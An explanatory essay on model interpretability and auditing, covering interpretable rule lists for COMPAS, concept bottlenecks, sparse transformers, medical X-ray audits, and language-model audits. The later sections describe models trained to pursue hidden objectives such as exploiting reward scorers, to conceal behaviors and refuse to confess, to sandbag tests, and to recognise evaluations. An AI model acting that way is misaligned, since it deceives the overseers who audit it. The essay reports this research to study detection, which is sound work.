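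Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its output in its written reasoning. In models that earlier training had made harder to monitor, the method restored much of the lost monitorability. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict safety-related behavior on three benchmarks. The paper still describes written reasoning as something a model learns to produce because it is useful, and which is not guaranteed to be a complete account of the computation.

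## Whether accurate models must be opaque

Even when a model learns to write fuller reasoning, nobody can read the network itself. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid such networks for high-stakes decisions, like whether to release someone on bail. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she rejects the common belief that accurate models must be opaque. She wants developers to use interpretable models instead, which are restricted in form so that people can follow them. A short list of rules is one example, though she thinks the right restriction depends on the use.

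Rudin argues against explaining an opaque model, by which she means building a second, simpler model to imitate it, like the local surrogates that LIME fits. If the imitation were completely faithful, the simple model could make the decisions and nobody would need the original. If it agreed with the original in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations would be wrong. People who can't tell which tenth can't trust the explanations, and so, in Rudin's view, they can't trust the opaque model either.

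Running both models on a case shows whether they agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score and found that it does not seem to depend linearly on age. Once they accounted for this, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so in a linear model that fits age badly, race can compensate for the poor fit.

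The dilemma applies less to tests that answer a single question, such as rerunning the loan model with a different address, because they don't imitate the model.

### Why a simple model may be hiding among the good ones

Rudin also makes a positive claim, that for many problems a readable model exists that is as accurate as any other. The argument starts from the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

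$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

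A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The argument treats each model as a point, with similar models close together. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius $\delta$, the simple model nearest the ball's center is also in the set and is therefore nearly as accurate as the best model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this argument to several balls. If four balls fit in the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

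Noise enlarges the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. Suppose a simple rule predicts that everyone in a certain group will be arrested again, and a complicated model identifies a subgroup, a tenth of all defendants, whose real risk is only 48%. The complicated model predicts no arrest for them and is right 52% of the time instead of 48%, so its overall accuracy is just 0.4 percentage points higher. If outcomes were certain, the simple rule could be wrong about the entire subgroup, and correcting it would add ten points. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin says that noisy data on loans, crime and health often can't support a complicated model.

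However, a large Rashomon set is not enough unless every complicated model also has a simple one nearby. That assumption can fail, at least if "simple" means using few inputs. For example, a classifier that averages any 5,000 of the 10,000 weak measurements is right 98.3% of the time, within two points of the classifier that uses them all. The number of ways to choose the 5,000 has about 3,000 digits, but no model that uses only a hundred measurements comes close to that accuracy.

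Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods before searching the Rashomon set for a readable model. If the methods all perform about equally well, the set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. The search can still be computationally hard.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known result of such a search comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They used ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimizes the training error plus a penalty for each rule. They set the penalty so that each added rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. The program discards a group of lists once it can prove that none of them could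 beat the best found so far, so when it finishes, it has proved that no list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. It produced the following list, in which the first rule that applies decides the case.

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. If the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
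4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues split the data into ten parts, then trained a list on each set of nine parts and tested it on the remaining one. The lists varied slightly, and about three in ten had an extra rule. They were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. The results for each method varied by almost two points from one part to another, so the two are about equally accurate. A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If each answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

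The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it may appear. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and Rudin concedes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The tie therefore shows that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret score. Angelino and colleagues report a result more relevant to complexity. They found no significant difference between their lists and several standard methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. However, they ran most of those methods with default settings and gave them the same coarse inputs as the lists.

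The test also ignored some of the information in COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, because the researchers counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. If COMPAS separated defendants with a 60% risk from those with a 90% risk, the test gave it no credit when both groups scored above the cutoff. A judge might care about that difference, which the rule list can't express.

The lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black defendants than for White ones, so readability did not make the predictions more equal. None of the lists used race, even when CORELS had the option, but Black defendants in the data were on average younger and had longer records (4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for White defendants). Anyone who reads a list can see that youth and prior offenses produce the disparity, and can argue about whether a court should count them.

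### From tables to pictures

Breiman wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was comparing complex methods with linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s, which computers built one branch at a time without looking for the best whole tree. Today's computers can often find a small tree that is about as accurate as a complex model.

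Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of prior offenses. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Showing a readable model to the engineers helped far more, because they noticed errors in the data that she could correct.

Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate image recognition and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. The diagnosis attached to a chest X-ray, however, may be wrong or uncertain, which should favor simple models. Yet a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about pixels would be useless, as would one about single moments in a sound recording. Simple models seem to need inputs that someone has already turned into meaningful measurements, and that step can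 lose information. This may partly explain why hand-made measurements of the retina predicted sex less well than networks did.

For images, Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that networks which classify pictures by comparing them with stored cases can be as accurate as unrestricted ones. A user who sees that the network matched two image patches may still have to guess whether it matched them by color, texture or shape.

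### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model is designed to name the properties it uses to classify a picture. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one network that predicts a list of concepts from the picture and a second model that predicts the class from those concepts alone. For an animal, the concepts might be "striped" and "has hooves". If the second model is a weighted sum, a user can see how much "striped" contributed to the answer "zebra", correct the concept, and see how the answer changes. The training pictures need labels for every concept as well as for the class.

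The concept values are usually probabilities, so they can contain information that the concept names don't describe. Suppose the first network gives "striped" a value of 0.92 for every zebra and 0.90 for every tiger. Both values correctly indicate stripes, but the second model can separate the animals perfectly by checking whether the value is above 0.91. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept called "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model recognize men. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so developers can easily miss it.

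*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the kind that concerns the final answer as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept label, $\hat C_i$ is the model's value for it, and $Y$ is the class. The function $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, stripes alone can't distinguish a zebra from a tiger, but the model's value for "striped" can.

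*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the label "striped" no longer had anything to do with stripes. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance. LF-CBM, a well-known design, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its concepts can evidently carry unexplained correlations under familiar names. The paper's own design and one that rounds each concept to yes or no both stayed at or near chance. However, rounding prevents a model from using any information that the list of concepts leaves out.

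Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied the idea to language with Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model splits its last internal state into three parts that add up exactly to the whole: known concepts from a library of over 33,000, a much larger number of unknown concepts that nobody has labeled, and a remainder. On standard benchmarks it came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also found that the loss in performance did not grow with scale, although the parts that handle concepts made up 89% of the smallest model, which distorts the trend.

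The measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts counts known and unknown concepts together. If the known concepts contribute 1, the unknown concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, but people can name the concepts behind only 10% of the prediction. This split also covers only the model's last step, because an ordinary, opaque network still determines which concepts are active.

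### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers tried to make those earlier steps readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each unit then had few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

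The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. The quotation circuit needed 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies the type.

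Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, so the researchers had used the explanation to predict a failure that nobody had observed.

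Among models of the same total size, the sparser ones predicted code less well. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Enlarging a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but they could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

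A later LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, questions the circuits themselves. It repeated the method and usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. It then set a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. In another test, many circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually got right. The search can evidently assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. The post fixed units outside the circuit at zero instead of at their average, which made circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. It presents its results as a criticism of the search rather than of sparse training.

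In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, had a language model write a rule for where this changed the predictions, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model of the same design, and 15% in OpenAI's sparse model. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

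The cost may also fall. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, limited how many features can be active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. They estimate that their model with 1.3 billion weights cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as an equally capable dense one. That is far less than 100 times, but still expensive for a company training a leading model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) says that matching dense language models in this way is currently impractical.

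### Choosing a model for a given use

For language, there is currently a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and someone who shares Breiman's priorities can defend the opaque model. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a readable model that is wrong more often will harm more people. Testing measures those errors directly, while reading a rule shows only that it seems sensible. If an opaque model correctly diagnoses 95% of 10,000 patients and a readable one 93%, choosing the readable model means 200 more wrong diagnoses.

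Rudin's side can reply that doctors make the final decisions. If doctors can see why the readable model reached its answer, they may catch some of its 700 errors. The opaque model makes only 500, but it gives doctors less information for catching them. The readable model is better if doctors correct over 200 more errors with it, after subtracting any right answers they overrule. To find out, a hospital would have to assign doctors at random to one model or the other and count the errors in their final decisions.

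Measuring the accuracy gap also requires a serious attempt at both kinds of model. Rudin proposes requiring organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A company selling an opaque model has little reason to build a good interpretable one, so outsiders should be able to try. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* mentions a competition whose organizers wrongly believed that no accurate and interpretable model existed for their data.

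Small differences in accuracy take a lot of data to measure. If two models disagree about a fifth of cases, a difference of half a percentage point reaches twice its standard error only after about 32,000 cases. The cases should also come from sites whose data neither model was trained on. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-rays, which indicates the type of machine. If an opaque model is more accurate because of a shortcut like that, its lead should shrink or disappear at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently.

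## What an audit can establish without an explanation

Running a model at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently is a small audit, and the people who do it don't have to understand the network. They need a claim specific enough to be proved false, a standard for deciding whether it holds, enough access to test it, and independence from anyone who gains if the model passes. For example, "This model misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs at these three hospitals" can be tested because it names the cases, the error and the limit, while "This model is safe for chest X-rays" is too vague.

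A single query can refute a claim that a model never does something, but queries can't confirm the claim when there are too many inputs to try. Auditors can check a claim about an average, such as an error rate, to within a margin of error that shrinks with more tests. Outputs alone can't show how a model reaches its answers, since different circuits can produce the same outputs.

Some claims that developers make are hard to settle this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that the developer did not intend. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Good behavior in tests supports this claim but can't settle it, since "unknown" covers whatever the tests did not look for, and "very unlikely" gives no number to check.

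What an examiner can test depends on the level of access.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Comparing outputs for chosen inputs |
| Queries and patients' records | Comparing error rates between hospitals or groups |
| Training data and code | Searching the data and retraining altered versions |
| Weights | Reading and changing internal activity |
| Internal documents and staff | Checking how the developer tested the model and what it left out |

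### New hospitals and groups of patients

Testing a network at a new site requires only queries and correct answers. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks on chest X-rays from four hospitals. The table shows how well two of them detected an enlarged heart, measured by AUC. One was trained only on X-rays from the first hospital, and the other on all the collections.

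| Tested on X-rays from | Trained at the first hospital only | Trained on all the collections |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health, Maryland | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Boston | 0.756 | 0.840 |
| Stanford | 0.734 | 0.803 |
| Alicante, Spain | 0.890 | 0.926 |

The first network did much worse in Boston and at Stanford, but so did the second, which had trained on X-rays from there. Those images are probably harder to classify or have less reliable labels. At Stanford, this could account for 0.104 of the first network's drop of 0.173. The rest may come from a shortcut that worked only in Maryland, or from training on less varied patients. The test doesn't show why the network does worse, but the drop it measures may be enough reason to reject the network.

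A new site is a valuable test because it breaks many accidental correlations at once, including those nobody has thought of. It can't expose a correlation that all the sites share, as with race recognition.

A subgroup test compares a model's errors between groups of patients. For a continuous trait like age, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) fitted two curves in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. One gives the chance that the network detects the disease in a sick patient of a given age, and the other gives the chance of a false alarm in a healthy one. They call the average steepness of the two curves separation, $s$. Over an age difference of $\Delta a$ years, the odds change by a factor of about $e^{s\Delta a}$. A separation of 0 means no steady trend with age, and 0.02 means the odds change by about 22% per decade.

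In their networks for three chest findings, Brown and colleagues found separations of 0.01 to 0.02, which they consider probably unacceptable. A gap like this has several possible causes. The disease may look different in older patients, their labels may be less reliable, or the training set may contain too few of them. The network may also be using age as a shortcut, which a subgroup test can't distinguish from the other causes.

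### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

To find out whether a shortcut causes the gap, Brown and colleagues trained a family of networks that encode age to different degrees. They call the method shortcut testing.

1. They gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age, which shared all the earlier layers.
2. During training, they multiplied the slopes from the age output by a chosen factor before these reached the shared layers. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one trains them to discard it.
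3. They trained networks with 25 different factors and five random starts for each, 125 in all.
4. They used a probe to measure how strongly each frozen network encoded age.
5. They calculated each network's separation and checked whether it rose with the encoding of age.

If the network uses age as a shortcut, encoding it more strongly should widen the gap between younger and older patients. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with larger gaps.

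| Task | Training data | Correlation | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, by age | Original: sick patients 3 years older on average | 0.22 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, by age | Biased: sick patients 11 years older | 0.67 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, by age | Balanced: similar ages | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, by race | CheXpert | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, by age | Skin photographs: acne patients 19 years younger | 0.18 | No |

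The first three rows are a good check of the method, because Brown and colleagues controlled how useful age was and the correlation changed accordingly. They also compared networks that encoded age about equally strongly, predicting it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. The average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384, or 24 times as large, for those trained on biased data. An auditor who measured only the encoding would therefore have learned nothing about the harm.

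The acne result is less convincing. The network was much less likely to detect acne in older patients, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But the correlation of 0.18 narrowly missed statistical significance, while the 0.22 for fluid around the lungs just reached it. With a little over 100 networks in each comparison, a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The test gives a reason to look for other causes, such as acne that looks different in older skin, but it does not rule out that the network used age.

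Changing the encoding on purpose gives better evidence than Yang and colleagues' comparison of networks that happened to differ. But the examiner needs the training data and must train the network 125 times. The result also applies to the training method, and not strictly to the network that a hospital has bought. The retrained networks do give the examiner alternatives to choose from. For the enlarged heart, some of them were as accurate as the original and had smaller racial gaps.

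### Adding one finding to an X-ray

An examiner who can only query a model can still change its inputs. Pasting a tag onto an X-ray is easy, but adding a disease requires a realistic image of how that patient's X-ray would look with the disease. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, which produces such images from an X-ray and a short text prompt. It combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a general image-editing method.

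Two radiology readers examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight findings tested, the edit had added the finding in 89% to 99% of cases. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two findings, emphysema and lung nodules.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no reported disease, made six versions of each with one added finding, and ran four existing models on every version. In all four models, adding one finding changed the predictions for other diseases. If a model judges each disease separately, adding fluid around the lungs should hardly affect its prediction for a hernia. In a model called ElixrB, the percentile ranks of the predictions for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs typically rose by 58 to 75 points when a different disease was added. Even in Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised all the other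 predictions by 20 to 58 points.

The models may have learned that patients with one disease often have others. That is true of hospital patients, but it means that a high pneumonia score may only indicate that something is wrong. The score would mislead a doctor who used it to choose a treatment.

The edits did not always add only the intended disease. The readers found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the X-rays that should have had only some other disease, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those X-rays was often right. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the edits may include changes too subtle for readers to see, which is a serious concern because such changes can strongly affect an image classifier's predictions. One control would be to run healthy X-rays through the editor without adding a disease and check whether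 the predictions stay the same.

The edited pictures were also useful for training. Cooke and colleagues trained one network on the Maryland X-rays alone and another on those X-rays plus edited versions of them. On X-rays from Alicante, adding the edited versions raised the AUC for hernia from 0.784 to 0.898 but slightly lowered the AUC for a lung mass, from 0.841 to 0.833. Training on the edits also made the network tend to underestimate one disease when another was present, because each edit had added exactly one disease.

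### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an examiner draws 3,000 cases at random from those a model will meet in use, and the model gets every one right. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The chance is 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

If a model passes all 3,000 tests in an audit, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, since a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such audits. When no test fails, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million tests. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the limit to 0.16%.

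A model that makes a million decisions a day could pass the audit and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The 0.1% limit is also an average over all cases. If 1% of patients have a pacemaker, only about 30 of the tests involve one, and 30 clean tests put the failure rate for those patients below about 10%. A model that always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

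The calculation applies only to the distribution from which the examiner drew the cases. It gives no limit for cases from a scanner that the hospital buys next year. A language model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its risk assessment, the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company thinks. In that case, more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but no better as a guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

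### Correlations that nobody has named

Subgroup tests, shortcut testing and RoentMod all require the examiner to name the feature being tested, such as age, race or a second disease. The examiner also needs either a record of that feature for every patient or a way to add it to the image. If a network relies on the padding under the patient's knee, and no one recorded the padding, it can pass all three tests.

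Running more tests doesn't solve this if they all start from the same list of suspected attributes. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined 20 methods for finding shortcuts in a network's internal description of each image in *ShortKit-ML*. They compared 13, all of which need the user to supply the suspected attribute. Three of these reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none.

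Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but the rule would have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods detected. On X-rays from Boston, five of 13 methods flagged race, but three of those five always raise an alarm. Without them, two of ten flagged it. Most of these methods detect whether a network encodes an attribute, not whether it relies on it.

Some methods can search for flaws without anyone first suspecting a particular one. Cajas and colleagues mention GEORGE and Domino, which group cases by the network's internal activity and look for groups with many errors. These could find a group of patients whom the network often misdiagnoses before anyone knew what the patients had in common. But they can find only flaws that cause errors in the test data. They would probably miss a shortcut that works at every hospital in the test, because it would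 cause few errors. The knee X-ray study shows how easily a network can find such shortcuts.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

One way to measure what auditors miss is to plant a flaw and see whether they find it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on patients' data to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a certain group, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. The errors were large; for example, a patient in the underestimated group whose risk should have been 50% was predicted to have a 27% risk.

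The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models. It examined each one three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. A simple program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. Liu and Yang also gave the auditor access to the weights of two networks that had no planted flaws, but this hardly improved its descriptions of them.

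The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. An examiner can deal with false alarms by testing each report with further queries, as Liu and Yang recommend. It is harder to know what the auditor would have found if the prompt had not named the three kinds of problem to look for.

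Auditors of language models may also have to deal with concealment. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it. One team is a tiny sample, and because it lacked both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show which of them mattered. In another 2025 exercise, auditors with only query access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

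AuditBench replaces human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the exercise many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They trained each behavior in two ways, on example conversations or on documents that describe the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

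The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun | No | 51.6% |
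| Pushing internal activity toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts. They work partly because they take the audited model out of its usual role. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool had the audited model write users' messages, the model made up users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue to the behavior.

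Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, 1 of 16 with chat alone, and 15 of 16 with each of two query-based tools. In another model, which cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder showed features for the format of test cases, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

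These results don't show that internal access is useless, since they come from one small agent. The successful teams in 2025 could search the training data, but none of this agent's tools allowed that. Such a search has limits too, because a model can pick up a trait from training on lists of numbers that look innocent to a reader.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Methods that find planted flaws may not find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, so planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually from varied data. A planted flaw also has a short description, because someone chose it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied language models with planted clinical biases and found that auditors with query access did better when a model's outputs stated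 its bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). A network's output can't describe a signal like the one for race in X-rays.

Some natural flaws should be easier to find than planted ones, because nobody has trained the model to deny them. The average success rate in AuditBench ranged from 22.2% for the hardest kind of model to 51.3% for the easiest, even though every kind had the same 14 behaviors, so no single rate can be assumed to hold for a natural flaw. Failures are more informative, because an auditor that misses a large planted error will probably also miss a smaller natural one of the same kind. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted flaws are provably undetectable by any practical test.

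### A review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has audited a leading developer's claims without knowing what flaws to expect. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of AI agents that these companies use internally.

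Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited ability is easier to test than one about a model's goals, but it depends on the model not hiding what it can do, and it gets weaker as models become more capable.

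Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither, and its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. Readers of favorable reviews still have to consider that a company with a veto might have blocked unfavorable ones.

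According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. It also gave them company computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different section of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research. The reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different questions, so the sharper disagreement may not be due to better access. Still,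 outsiders probably could not have judged from the published report alone whether the models had crossed the threshold.

### The right to an explanation

People affected by a decision may have a legal right to an explanation even if the AI system involved has passed an audit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or credit scoring. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices fall mainly under Annex I, so the article normally doesn't cover a network that reads chest X-rays.

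The EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026) shows the changes. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on August 2, 2026.

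Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed obligations, which suggests that it has applied since that date. But the amendment delayed those obligations for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027, so a company could argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect until then.

Existing methods can meet part of the requirement. A bank can explain the system's role without examining the inside of the network. It can say that the model produces a score, that the bank refuses applicants who score below a cutoff, and whether an employee can overrule the result. To explain the main elements of the decision, the bank can rerun the model with changes to the applicant's details and report which changes would have led to approval. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice indicated that this kind of information could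 be enough under EU data protection law. A list of SHAP scores would not reliably tell the applicant what to change.

This approach works when the inputs have names. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) offers a different approach for text. Schools and journals use detectors to flag writing that may come from AI, and the best detectors are opaque networks. Dugan and colleagues started with sparse autoencoder features from a language model, kept only those whose machine-written descriptions predicted their activity in other documents with a rank correlation of at least 0.7, and fitted a weighted sum of these features to detect AI text. For each decision, the system lists the features that contributed most, with their descriptions.

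On text similar to its training data, the best readable classifier had an AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.998 for the opaque detector. On one set of text from other sources, the readable classifier scored higher than the detector, 0.953 to 0.856. Although its weights are exact, the descriptions are approximate, so a student accused of using AI might get reasons that are partly wrong. The reasons also apply only to the readable classifier, so a school that keeps the opaque detector can't use them to justify its decisions.
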